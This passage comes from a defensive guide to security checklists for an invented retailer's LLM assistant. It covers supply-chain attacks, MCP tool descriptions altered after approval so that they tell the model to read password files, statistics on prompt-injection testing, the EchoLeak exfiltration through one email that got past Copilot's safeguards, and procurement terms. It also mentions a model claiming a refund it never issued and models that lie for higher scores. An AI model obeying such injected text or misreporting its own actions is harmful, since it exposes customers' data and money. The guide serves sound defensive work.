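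| Outbound network limits | Limits the harm | The gateway can reach only approved addresses |
| An inventory | Reveals the exposure | It covers past builds as well as the current one |

A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package an application installs, including packages that other packages bring in. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations had no pinned version and took the newest one. Applications could also get the bad versions indirectly, through other packages. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them accepted those versions. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official gateway image were not affected, because its makers had pinned its dependencies. The output of the common command `pip freeze` isn't a lock file, because it lists versions but no hashes.

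The pins also have to cover build tools and whatever those tools download. Docker's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), a copy of the official advisory on Trivy, describes users who had pinned trivy-action to a commit from before 9 April 2025. The copy they got was safe, but it fetched a second add-on without a pin, and the attackers had replaced that add-on.

Delaying installation of a new release works because other people install it first and may find problems. PyPI suggests three days as an example, and it stopped the LiteLLM attack in under three hours. But LiteLLM 1.82.8 was unusually easy to notice because a bug made it start copies of itself over and over. FutureSearch credits that bug with exposing the attack. Less noticeable malware might go undetected for more than three days. The delay should start at the registry's upload time, since the Trivy attackers forged the dates in their code. Security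 fixes need an exemption, because delaying them leaves known vulnerabilities open.

Narrower credentials could have protected LiteLLM's own releases, because a scanner doesn't need a publishing password. Trusted Publishers, PyPI's system of short-lived publishing credentials, would have made the attack harder. FutureSearch claims it would have prevented the attack, but malware inside the build process might still have misused the release step. LiteLLM's team is therefore also moving scans and releases into separate environments.

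Outbound limits need to block every address that isn't on a permitted list. The LiteLLM malware sent data to `models.litellm.cloud`, which looks like an address a LiteLLM gateway might use, so a person glancing at the traffic could easily have let it pass. If the Trivy malware couldn't reach its own server and found a suitable GitHub key, it created a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded the stolen data there. A company that allowed all traffic to GitHub wouldn't have stopped that upload. Malware that can't send anything out may still damage other machines on the same network.

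An inventory taken the day after the attack might show only a clean version, even if a bad one had run for an hour, so the retailer needs to keep the package list of every build. If a list contains a bad version, Datadog Security Labs advises treating all credentials on the affected machine as exposed. The retailer has to revoke the old credentials immediately. According to Docker's advisory, the attackers may have used an old credential to steal Trivy's new ones during the few days when its team was replacing them.

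The hypothetical retailer can turn this into two checklist items. The first requires a pinned version and hash for every package and build tool, and the reviewer changes one hash on a test server to confirm that installation fails. The second limits the gateway to a list of named addresses, and the reviewer tries to reach one that isn't on the list.

### What developers usually report

Most problems with AI components are less dramatic than the LiteLLM case. Nguyen, Le and Babar studied developers' complaints in *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which shares its title with the Plexal study. They collected 312,868 posts about security from Hugging Face and GitHub, then read and sorted a sample of 753.

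| Where the problem lay | Issues in the sample | Solutions in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| The application's software and machines | 945 | 369 |
| Packages, outside services and tools | 339 | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

The most common problem, in about a third of the posts, was incompatibility between files, frameworks or packages, which can crash an application. About a quarter concerned package security, most often old versions with known flaws. Many of the failures a checklist finds are therefore likely to be ordinary software faults with known fixes. Problems with models and data will probably take longer to fix, because developers offered few solutions for them.

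The totals are a poor guide to which risks are worst. Developers have far more reason to post about a broken package, which produces an error message, than about a poisoned dataset, which usually doesn't. The sample also overrepresents Hugging Face, which supplied about half its posts but under 3% of the full set. A reviewer who searches only vulnerability databases will miss much of what developers discuss, which is relevant to item 6. Only 320 of the 312,868 posts, about 0.1%, mentioned an official vulnerability number, and many of the others describe faults that would never get one.

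The researchers chose their projects in January 2025, when the Model Context Protocol (MCP) was only a few months old, so their results can't show how often tool servers cause problems.

### Tool servers

An application that uses MCP requests a list of tools from a tool server. The server returns each tool's name, description and input format, and the application puts the descriptions into the model's prompt so the model can choose a tool. Anyone who can edit a description can therefore give the model instructions that the customer never sees.

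Suppose the invented retailer wants its assistant to track parcels through a server run by a delivery company. The reviewer first needs to confirm that the delivery company runs it, for example by finding the server's address on the company's website. A listing in the public MCP registry is weak evidence. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026. Of the 17,190 with a usable GitHub link, 2,548 pointed to source code that was no longer there. Popularity on GitHub was only weakly related to safety.

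The reviewer then looks at the server's permissions. The parcel server needs only a tracking number, so it shouldn't receive the whole order or a key that gives access to other orders. If the retailer runs a tool server on its own machines, the code has the same access as the retailer's account. The reviewer should also check whether the server passes a user's credential to another service, because that service will then log the server's actions as the user's. The server should also require a login. Kraishan's scanner flagged 9.57% of the servers it examined for accepting network connections without one. He checked 42 of those warnings by hand and found 30 correct, which suggests a true figure nearer 7%.

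A server can change a tool's description after the user has approved it. In a test reported in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026), a server listed a harmless tool for reading folders. After the user approved it, the server returned a new description that told the model to read a file of cloud passwords first. The protocol did not alert the user to the change.

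Under the June 2025 version of the specification, some servers "should" announce changes to their tools (reproduced in Model Context Protocol, 2025), but a dishonest server can change its tools without announcing it. It can also mislabel how a tool behaves, and Model Context Protocol (2026) requires applications to distrust such labels by default.

The retailer has to detect changes itself. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, recommends storing hashes of approved tool definitions and asking for approval again when one changes. *MCP-38* (2026) thus gives the retailer a procedure that it could follow like this:

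1. Request the tool list and save the server's exact reply.
2. Have someone read every description and input format, using a viewer that shows hidden characters.
3. Store a hash of each definition with the approval.
4. Have the gateway recompute the hashes whenever it receives the list, and block any tool whose hash has changed.
5. Change one word on a test server and confirm that the gateway blocks the tool.

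Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* offers a free program that works in a similar way. The program treats the first definition it receives as trusted, so someone still has to do step 2.

Two studies measured how often servers change. Kraishan found that 51.1% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed what they advertised. In 4.2%, the server had moved to a different host under the same name. That could be an ordinary change of hosting company, but it would look the same if an attacker had taken over the publisher's account. The count would miss an attack that *MCP-38* describes, in which someone buys a server's expired domain, because the address in the registry stays the same. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found that only 11.9% of servers changed any part of their registry entry within 30 days. This is compatible with Kraishan's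 51.1%, which covers up to a year and leaves out servers that never published a second version.

Both studies probably miss the changes that matter most. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so neither study could measure changes to them between versions. A matching hash doesn't prove that a tool is unchanged either, because the delivery company could rewrite the code behind its tool without changing the description. The retailer can pin the code of a server it runs itself, but for a server that someone else runs, it has to rely on narrow permissions and limits on what the tool may do.

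### Hosted models

The fallback gives the reviewer even less to inspect, because the retailer has no file to hash. Nguyen and colleagues left commercial models out of one of their experiments partly because a supplier can update a model without notice. A reviewer can still ask about four kinds of change.

| What may change | What to ask the supplier for | What the retailer can check |
|---|---|---|
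| The model | A version name that always refers to the same weights | The gateway requests that name and not "latest" |
| Its availability | The retirement date, the notice period and what happens to requests afterwards | A named employee receives the notices |
| Filters and routing | A statement of whether these can change under the same version name | Answers to a fixed set of test prompts |
| Subcontractors | A list of them and the data each receives | Differences from the previous list |

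A fixed version name is useful but may cover only the weights. The supplier could add a stricter filter, change its own hidden instructions or send some requests to a smaller model at busy times, and the name in the gateway's settings would stay the same. The supplier should also say exactly what happens to requests for a retired version. If they fail, the retailer will notice quickly, but if the supplier redirects them to a newer model, the assistant will keep working with a model that nobody at the retailer has approved. The contract should oblige the supplier to give notice of changes to filters, hidden instructions and routing, and of retirements.

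To catch unannounced changes, the retailer can rerun the same prompts every week with the same settings and compare the results. Answers vary between runs, so it first has to learn how much they normally vary. Suppose the retailer has 200 test prompts and the fallback normally gets 2.5% of them wrong, or about five. The retailer decides to investigate whenever 12 or more answers are wrong. If each answer is an independent draw, the chances are as follows.

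| True error rate | Chance that one run raises the alarm |
|---|---|
| 2.5% (no change) | About 0.5% |
| 5% | About 30% |
| 10% | About 98% |

One run will usually catch a large change but has only about a 30% chance of catching a doubling of the error rate. Four weekly runs would catch the doubling about 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). The retailer should also count undeserved refunds separately, because a few of them can go unnoticed among harmless mistakes. An alarm means that something has probably changed, but only the supplier can explain what changed.

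### What should reopen an approval

An approval covers the system that the reviewer examined, so the reviewer should repeat some of the checks when that system changes. If every small update required a full review, developers would soon put off updates or stop reporting them. The invented retailer could use these rules.

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New main model or version | Items 2, 3 and 7, and how the assistant behaves |
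| New adapter or version | Items 3, 4 and 5, and how the adapter behaves with the current model |
| New tool or changed description | The publisher, permissions and hash, and what the tool makes possible together with the others |
| New permission or higher limit | The worst loss that the tool could now cause |
| New data source | Who can write to it, and whose data it may reveal |
| New supplier or subcontractor | Item 8, and what data the company receives |
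| Disclosed vulnerability | Whether any build contained the affected version, and which credentials it could reach |

The retailer must also update the inventory in item 1 after each event. It still needs a full check at fixed intervals, because some changes won't trigger the rules. For registry descriptions, Bharti likewise recommends a new check when the hash changes and a regular check of everything. He also tested whether auditors could save effort by checking only the entries that had changed most in the past. Checking the top 5% caught about 20% of later changes to descriptions, even among servers the auditor already knew. With only a few tools, the retailer can check them all.

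The retailer needs a source of vulnerability news that an attacker doesn't control, so it should subscribe to an independent vulnerability database as well as checking each project's own page. During the LiteLLM attack, the attackers used a stolen GitHub account to close the public warning, according to Proulx (2026). Hundreds of bots also filled the discussion with spam, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). An engineer who checked only the project's page might have concluded that the problem was over.

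Suppose the fallback's supplier announces that it will retire the current version in 60 days and recommends a successor. The supplier, notice period and results are invented. The main model and the adapter haven't changed, so their items don't need rechecking. The reviewer updates the inventory, confirms that the contract clause and account setting in item 8 apply to the successor, and asks whether the successor involves any new subcontractors. An engineer then runs the 200 prompts on both versions.

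The old version gets five wrong and the successor four, but three of the successor's mistakes are undeserved refunds and none of the old version's are. The retailer could reject the successor, or approve it only for answering questions and have the gateway withhold the refund tool whenever the fallback is in use. Customers who need a refund during an outage would then have to wait for an employee. If nobody finishes the review within the 60 days, the retailer should switch off the fallback before the supplier can redirect its requests.

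## Testing the running application

A checklist for a running application needs both repeated tests of the model's behavior and checks of the application's settings, with different pass conditions for each. An engineer found the successor model's undeserved refunds by running 200 prompts and counting the mistakes. To confirm that the gateway withholds the refund tool from the fallback model, the reviewer only has to read the gateway's settings and try one request.

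A structural item covers how the developers built and configured the application, including which tools the model can call, whose permissions those tools use, where the output can go, and what spending cap applies. An inspection can settle it, and one test usually confirms that the setting works. A behavioural item covers how the model responds to its input. Because the responses vary, repeated tests can only estimate the failure rate, so the pass condition has to specify how many trials to run and how many failures to allow.

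Checking the application's structure first saves work. For example, if the model can't reach the refund tool, auditors don't need to measure how often it would misuse the tool.

### Twelve items for the assistant

The table gives one item of each kind for six of the OWASP risks. The items and limits are invented.

| Risk | Structural item and pass condition | Behavioural item and pass condition |
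|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A customer's words alone can't cause a refund. The refund tool pays only if the retailer's own records show a return or a lost parcel. | Hostile text doesn't make the model request an undeserved refund. No such request in 300 different attempts. |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The model receives only the logged-in customer's orders. The search takes the customer number from the login, and one test account can't retrieve another's order. | The model doesn't reveal staff notes about an order. No note appears in 300 conversations that ask for one. |
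| Excessive agency | The model can search help pages, look up orders and request refunds. The live server offers no other tools, and none uses an employee's account. | The model doesn't request refunds that nobody asked for. No such request in 300 ordinary conversations. |
| Improper output handling | The chat window contacts no outside address by itself. A test answer containing an outside image causes no request. | The model links only to the retailer's website. No outside link in 300 answers. |
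| Unbounded consumption | Model calls stop at $300 a day in total and 50 cents a day per customer. A test account that reaches its limit gets no more calls. | Requests rarely set off long chains of model calls. At most 3 of 300 difficult requests need more than 20 calls. |
| Misinformation | The index holds only current policy pages. Each has an owner and a review date within the last 90 days. | Answers about returns agree with the policy. At most 3 wrong answers to 300 customer questions. |

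The assistant currently fails the structural item for prompt injection because the refund tool pays up to $200 whenever the model requests it. If the developers make the tool check the returns records first, a customer who fools the model can get only a refund the retailer already owes. The behavioural test is still useful because a model that is easy to fool will waste staff time and may cause harm by some route the reviewer missed. The 300 attempts should include hostile text in documents as well as in customers' messages.

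The checklist needs a behavioural item for disclosure only because the order records contain staff notes, such as "possible fraud", which the assistant doesn't need to answer customers. If a developer removes these notes from the data that the model receives, the reviewer can check that data once instead of checking 300 conversations. Before testing any behavioural item, it is worth trying to replace it with a similar inspection.

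Excessive agency can cause harm without an attacker. The test should include remarks like "I'm not sure these shoes fit" to check that the application doesn't treat them as refund requests. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP advises developers to limit the number of tools, what each tool can do, and its permissions. A reviewer who compares only tool names could miss that a refund tool can also change a customer's bank details.

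For output handling, the reviewer lists every place that receives the model's answers. Besides showing answers in the chat window, the retailer might copy them into emails or a customer database. The checklist needs a separate item for the model's choice of links, because blocking automatic requests doesn't stop a customer from clicking a bad link.

The spending cap limits the bill but doesn't keep the service running. If each account can spend 50 cents, an attacker with 600 accounts can use up the $300 cap and leave everyone else unable to use the assistant. The retailer needs to decide in advance who may raise the cap and what customers will see when the assistant reaches it.

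An accurate help page makes a correct answer more likely, but the model can still misread the page. The pass condition for misinformation allows three mistakes because a limit of zero would be too strict for this risk. A model with a true error rate of 1% would have only a 5% chance of answering all 300 questions correctly. With three mistakes allowed, its chance of passing is about 65%.

### Running a behavioural test

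Reviewers can use the tests in OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*. It has 32 numbered tests, of which 14 concern the application, 7 the model, 6 the infrastructure and 5 the data. According to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, OWASP released version 1.0 in November 2025. The next table pairs each risk with the tests whose titles fit it best.

| Risk | Tests in the guide |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | APP-01, prompt injection; APP-02, indirect prompt injection |
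| Sensitive information disclosure | APP-03, sensitive data leak; APP-07, prompt disclosure |
| Excessive agency | APP-06, agentic behaviour limits; INF-03, plugin boundary violations |
| Improper output handling | APP-05, unsafe outputs |
| Unbounded consumption | INF-02, resource exhaustion |
| Misinformation | APP-11, hallucinations; APP-13, over-reliance on AI |

Indirect prompt injection arrives in a document or web page that the model reads, not in the user's message. Citing test numbers makes reports easier to compare, provided they also give the number of trials and the settings.

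The invented retailer could run its behavioural tests like this:

1. Define a failure and decide where to look for it. For refunds, look in the refund tool's log, because a model can claim to have paid a refund without calling the tool.
2. Copy the live configuration to a test system with invented customers and a payment account that moves no money. Include the adapter, system prompt, filters and randomness settings.
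3. Write the cases, and note where the text in each one enters the application.
4. Run each case in a new conversation so that earlier messages don't affect it.
5. Have two people judge unclear results separately.
6. After a fix, run the old cases again and add new ones.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz followed a similar procedure with their sandbox chatbot. They wrote 50 hostile prompts of five kinds, ran each three times, and had two people classify the responses. Attacks succeeded 80% of the time at first, but the rate fell to 15% after the researchers removed markup from retrieved documents and put labels around the text of customers' emails.

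The improvement is large, but the published success rates seem to be rounded, since 30 runs of each kind of attack can't give exactly 75% or 85%. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz also measured the same five kinds of attack before and after the fixes. A defence that stops familiar attacks may do much worse against unfamiliar ones, so step 6 adds new cases.

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* leaves conventional penetration testing to other guides, so the retailer has to arrange that separately.

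### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the assistant has 300 ordinary test conversations and never requests a refund that nobody asked for. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 conversations without a failure would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

When there are no failures, the exact bound on the failure rate p comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where n is the number of trials. Dividing 3 by n gives almost the same answer. The next table shows how the bound changes with more failures or trials, and the maximum number of daily failures it implies at 10,000 conversations a day.

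| Trials | Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 160 |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% | 260 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% | 1 |

After 300 clean trials, the assistant could therefore still be issuing about 100 unrequested refunds a day, worth up to $20,000. The true number may be far lower, but the test can't show that. The retailer would need 30,000 clean trials to lower the bound to one a day, which is as many conversations as the assistant has in three days. Adding a check to the refund tool's code is much cheaper than running that many trials.

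The calculation requires independent trials that resemble real conversations. If an engineer writes 30 prompts and runs each ten times, the result is strong evidence about those 30 prompts but much weaker evidence about other things customers might write. The reviewer should therefore ask for the number of different cases as well as the total number of runs. Real messages, with personal details removed, make better cases than polite, correctly spelled ones written by the development team.

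### When an attacker can try again

A low failure rate gives less protection when the same person can keep trying. If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each try, the chance that it works at least once in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. After 300 tries, it is about 95%.

Real attack attempts aren't fully independent of one another. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the security firm Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025.

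| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The last column is calculated from the rate for one attempt. The measured rate rises more slowly, probably because some test situations are easy to attack and others are so hard that further attempts achieve little. A buyer should ask for the measured rate at several numbers of attempts, because a calculation from the one-attempt rate can be badly wrong. Even the measured 63% would be far too high for an assistant that relied on the model alone to protect its refunds. *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, Anthropic's post about the same model, calls prompt injection "far from a solved problem".

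Message limits slow this kind of attack. If the invented assistant allows 20 messages an hour, 100 tries take one account five hours, and the gateway could alert an employee after a few suspicious messages. But an attacker can download the main model and the adapter, practise on a private copy without limit, and then send the retailer only the message that works.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who practises also undermines the 95% bound, because the bound applies only to attempts like those in the test and the attacker looks for a different one. Suppose one wording fools the assistant 80% of the time, but none of the 300 test attempts uses it. The test could record no successful attacks, and anyone who found the wording would still usually succeed. More trials of the same kind wouldn't help. A backdoor is an extreme case, since its author may be the only person who knows the trigger.

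A fixed test uses attacks written beforehand, while in an adaptive test the attacker changes the attack based on how the application responds. The results can be very different. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, with automatic approval of actions switched on. No attack succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each, but the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack that worked roughly 60–80% of the time.

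Treating the 720 runs as independent would give an upper bound of about 0.4%. Counting each scenario once gives about 4%, which is more cautious but still far below Rehberger's 60–80%. His sample was small and he chose a route he expected to work, so his figure isn't the rate at which ordinary attacks succeed. The two results don't contradict each other, because the commissioned test measured success across a set of scenarios and Rehberger showed that at least one attack outside that set worked well.

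AI developers have run into the limits of fixed tests too. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models already scored too well on the common robustness tests for the tests to be of much more use. OpenAI therefore trained another model to search for attacks. An automated attacker can try far more variations than a person can, though it may share blind spots with the models it learned to attack.

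The invented retailer could hire a tester for three days and provide the system prompt, a description of the filters, and test accounts. The tester may change the attack after every failure. The report should give the time spent, the worst result, and the steps that led to it. If the tester finds nothing, the retailer has learned that one skilled person failed in three days, and it shouldn't turn this into a percentage. It can instead base the pass condition on losses. For example, the application could pass if the tester never obtains an undeserved refund or another customer's data, no matter how often the tester fools the model.

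### Published injection figures

Developers publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) on a benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Attackers succeeded against it 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.8, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

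At a 2.0% success rate over 15 attempts, one in 50 attackers would succeed on average in situations like those in the benchmark. This is a large improvement on earlier models, but $200 refunds would still need protection.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. The 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is therefore about 2.3%, and it applies only to attacks like those in the test, so the headline claims more than the evidence supports.

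A figure also means little without the setting and safeguards. VentureBeat reports results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model.

| Setting for Opus 4.6 | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Graphical interface, extended thinking on | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface, extended thinking on | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
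| Graphical interface, extended thinking on | 200 | On | 57.1% |

A seller could truthfully quote either 0% or 78.6% for the same model. Before using the figures for Opus 5, or any newer model, a reviewer should check the card for which safeguards were on. The reviewer may not be able to tell from the model's name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes them as the same model with different safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

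Gray Swan's independent Frontier Hazard Tracker found that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest rate, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan sells AI safety services, so it has an interest in the results, but it says it funds these public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

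Open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate in the tracker's results, which matters to the invented retailer because its main model is open-weight. The retailer can't assume that a hosted model's good score applies to its own 8-billion-parameter model, and no public benchmark includes its combination of model, adapter, system prompt and refund tool. Published figures can help it choose which models to try, but it still has to test the whole assistant.

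### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches employees' emails and files to answer their questions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider could steal internal data by sending an employee one email. If Copilot retrieved the email while answering a later question, instructions in the email could make Copilot put private data into its answer. The employee's software then sent the data to the outsider's server without the employee clicking anything.

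The security company Aim Security found the EchoLeak flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, before the public advisory on 11 June, so a vulnerability scan like the one in item 6 would never have shown it as open. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers, so EchoLeak is evidence of what researchers could do, not of an actual theft.

Aim's researchers got past all three of Copilot's relevant safeguards: a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for outside links, and a list of addresses from which the chat window could load images. The next table applies the kinds of checklist item described above to Copilot as it was before the fix.

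| Check | Likely effect on EchoLeak |
|---|---|
| Inspect whether outsiders' text enters the same prompt as private data | Finds the underlying weakness |
| Run a fixed set of hostile emails | Probably misses it, because the classifier catches familiar wording |
| Let a tester adapt to each safeguard | Finds it, given enough time and skill |
| Inspect every address that the chat window may contact | Finds it only if the reviewer also checks whether a permitted service can pass data on |
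| Limit the files that Copilot can open for each employee | Doesn't prevent it, but reduces what an attacker can steal |
| Compare Copilot's tools with an approved list | Misses it, because the data left through the answer |
| Cap spending | No effect |

The check on outside addresses would have been the most useful, provided the reviewer traced each route to its end. A reviewer who saw only trusted company names on the list could easily have approved it. The check on mixed text would also have found a problem, but Copilot is useful largely because it combines emails with internal files, so a buyer would have had to accept the weakness, restrict the product or refuse it.

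Reddy and Gujral recommend strictly separating outside text from trusted text. One method they suggest is to put labels around the outside text and tell the model not to follow instructions inside them. This probably helps, as it seemed to in the sandbox test, but it still depends on the model following that rule, so a reviewer should treat it as a behavioural defence. A structural defence would keep outsiders' emails out of any prompt that contains private files, though this would also prevent some useful answers.

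Most of these checks were available only to Microsoft. A customer could limit which files each employee's Copilot could open, but it couldn't inspect the classifier or test the fix before Microsoft installed it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related flaw, ShadowLeak, in OpenAI's ChatGPT Deep Research. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring on the customer's computers might not have detected the leak, and limits on the customer's network wouldn't have stopped it.

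According to the same analysis, Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or high. A rule that blocks only critical vulnerabilities would therefore block EchoLeak under Microsoft's score but not under the database's. The invented retailer's item 6 applies under either score because it covers both high and critical ratings.

### Assuming the model will be fooled

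Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's 2026 list advises developers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model can do and where its output can go. EchoLeak supports this advice because the classifier failed and nothing after it stopped the data from leaving.

At present, if 50 people tricked the invented assistant into paying them $200 each in one day, the retailer would lose $10,000. With the check in the refund tool, they would get only what the retailer owed them. A daily limit on total refunds would cap the loss if that check also failed, though it might delay some honest customers' refunds.

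The advice doesn't help much when the model gives a wrong answer without exceeding its permissions. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that the returns period is 14 days when it is 30, so the customer never asks for a refund on the shoes. The application still passes every structural item, because the model hasn't called a tool, revealed private data or contacted an outside address. The refund tool can't catch the mistake because it only checks requests that the model submits.

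Restrictions can't remove these mistakes unless the retailer stops the assistant from answering questions about returns. The retailer could show customers the exact policy text beside each answer and let them ask for an employee. It could also have two employees check 300 randomly chosen real conversations every month. For ordinary mistakes, this sample gives a better estimate of how common they are than prompts written by engineers, because it comes from the conversations the retailer wants to know about. The sample could easily miss an attack that only a few people use.

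## Buying: questionnaires, supplier documents and contract terms

The retailer can also run these tests on its fallback model, but only from outside, so it has to ask the supplier about anything it can't test that way. It should ask before signing, while the supplier still wants the sale.

Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, argue that standard government purchasing looks at cost, the seller's stability and contract performance, but not at where a model's training data came from or how well the model withstands attacks. They worked from existing literature and didn't examine a sample of purchases, so they can't say how common the omission is.

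When a buyer takes a checklist item to a seller, it becomes a question, a request for proof and a contract term. The seller answers the question by stating a fact, the reviewer uses the proof to check it, and the term gives the buyer a right if the fact changes. A buyer needs all three. Many contracts cancel promises the seller made before signing, so the seller's answers alone may not protect the buyer. A term without proof may bring compensation only after the harm, and only if the buyer discovers the breach.

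### Model origin, model changes and training data

The better questions in the table are adapted from GovRAMP's *Asking Your Providers About AI* (2026), a guide for US government buyers of cloud products. The other rows are suggestions for the invented retailer.

| | Model origin | Notice of model changes | Customer data in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question that invites "yes" | Does your model come from a trusted source? | Do you tell customers about changes? | Do you keep our data private? |
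| Better question | Who trained the weights behind this version, and which base model did they start from? | Which changes do you announce, and how many days ahead? | Which companies may use our data to train, tune or improve a model? |
| Proof | A dated record that names the base model and its version | The last three notices, with the dates of the changes | The data terms of the supplier and each subcontractor |
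| What the buyer can check itself | The base model's own page and licence | Whether its own test results shifted without a notice | The training setting in its own account |
| Contract term | The supplier names the base model and asks before replacing it | 30 days' notice of new weights, filters, hidden instructions or routing, and a right to leave | No use of the retailer's data to train, tune or improve any model or filter without written permission |

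When asked where a model comes from, sellers often say where it is hosted. A seller that hosts everything in its own data centre could still be running a model that someone else trained. GovRAMP warns that even an open-source model with no network connection may derive from a foreign base model. The buyer needs the base model's name to look up its licence and any security warnings. Asking the model who made it is no substitute, since the answer may be wrong.

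The buyer should base the notice period for changes on how long its own review takes. Suppose the invented retailer needs five working days to run its test prompts, five to judge unclear answers and five to fix what it finds. That comes to three weeks, so 14 days' notice would leave it running a model it had not finished checking. The term should also list the changes it covers. If it covers only "material" changes, the supplier will probably decide what is material. An exception for urgent security fixes is reasonable, provided the supplier reports them soon afterwards. GovRAMP also suggests asking whether the customer can delay an update or return to an earlier version, options that are more useful than notice alone.

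The promise not to train on customer data depends on what the supplier means by "train". A supplier could keep that promise and still use the retailer's conversations to tune a filter or write test questions, and its employees could read customers' addresses in the process. The buyer should also ask how long the supplier keeps conversations for other purposes, and whether it will delete them on request. GovRAMP recommends asking whether a customer can refuse training without giving up the AI features, because some products may control both with one setting.

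The buyer can check the setting but can't see whether the supplier follows it. The retailer could send a few invented orders containing unusual phrases and later test whether a newer model completes them. If it does, that is strong evidence that the model was trained on the orders, but a negative result would show very little because models don't reproduce most of their training data.

### Questions that a seller can get wrong

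A seller can truthfully answer yes to each question in the first row without giving the buyer anything to check. The same is true of "Do you test your model for prompt injection?", because a seller can honestly say yes if one employee tried three attacks last year.

A better request is: "Send the latest injection test results for the version we would buy, with the date, the number of attempts, the safeguards that were on, and 20 of the cases." The retailer can then run those cases on a trial account. If the supplier reported no successful attacks and the retailer gets four, either the two used different settings or the report is wrong, and the supplier has to explain the difference. OWASP's AISVS is a good source of wording for such requests.

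GovRAMP advises buyers to request documents the seller may already have, such as a model card or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, instead of sending another form. This saves work on both sides, and a document written before the sale is harder to tailor to the buyer's questions. But it may not address those questions, so the buyer should match each document to a checklist item before accepting it. GovRAMP's signs of a strong answer include claims about data use that the customer can verify and a provider who openly names the product's risks.

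### The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a US non-profit, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, which has 247 controls in 18 domains and a companion questionnaire with 320 questions (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). Most of the domains come from CSA's older matrix for cloud services and cover areas such as encryption, staff and data centres. One new domain, with 13 controls, covers model security.

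The matrix also assigns responsibility for each control. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) lists the five roles: model provider, cloud service provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and AI customer. One company can have several roles. The invented retailer is an application provider because it built the assistant, and an AI customer because it buys the fallback. It also runs its main model itself, so it is responsible for some of the work on that model that a supplier does for the fallback.

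Responsibility for prompt injection is divided among the model provider, the application builder and the customer. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) has auditors check whether the model provider screens inputs for hostile text, attacks its own model regularly and acts on the results. The application builder has to limit what the assistant's refund tool will pay, because the provider's measures don't. The customer has to configure the service and examine its own use of it, so Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* has auditors confirm that customers don't rely solely on the provider's audits.

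The roles don't always make clear who is responsible for a control. For example, the guidelines for model providers include a control on safe file formats, but the steps under it concern the orchestrated service provider's responsibility. This looks like a drafting mistake, but a supplier and a buyer who both relied on the text could each conclude that someone else was responsible. The contract should therefore name the company responsible for each important control.

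Bregkou also compares the matrix with other frameworks, and a supplier could easily claim too much from the comparison.

| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 |
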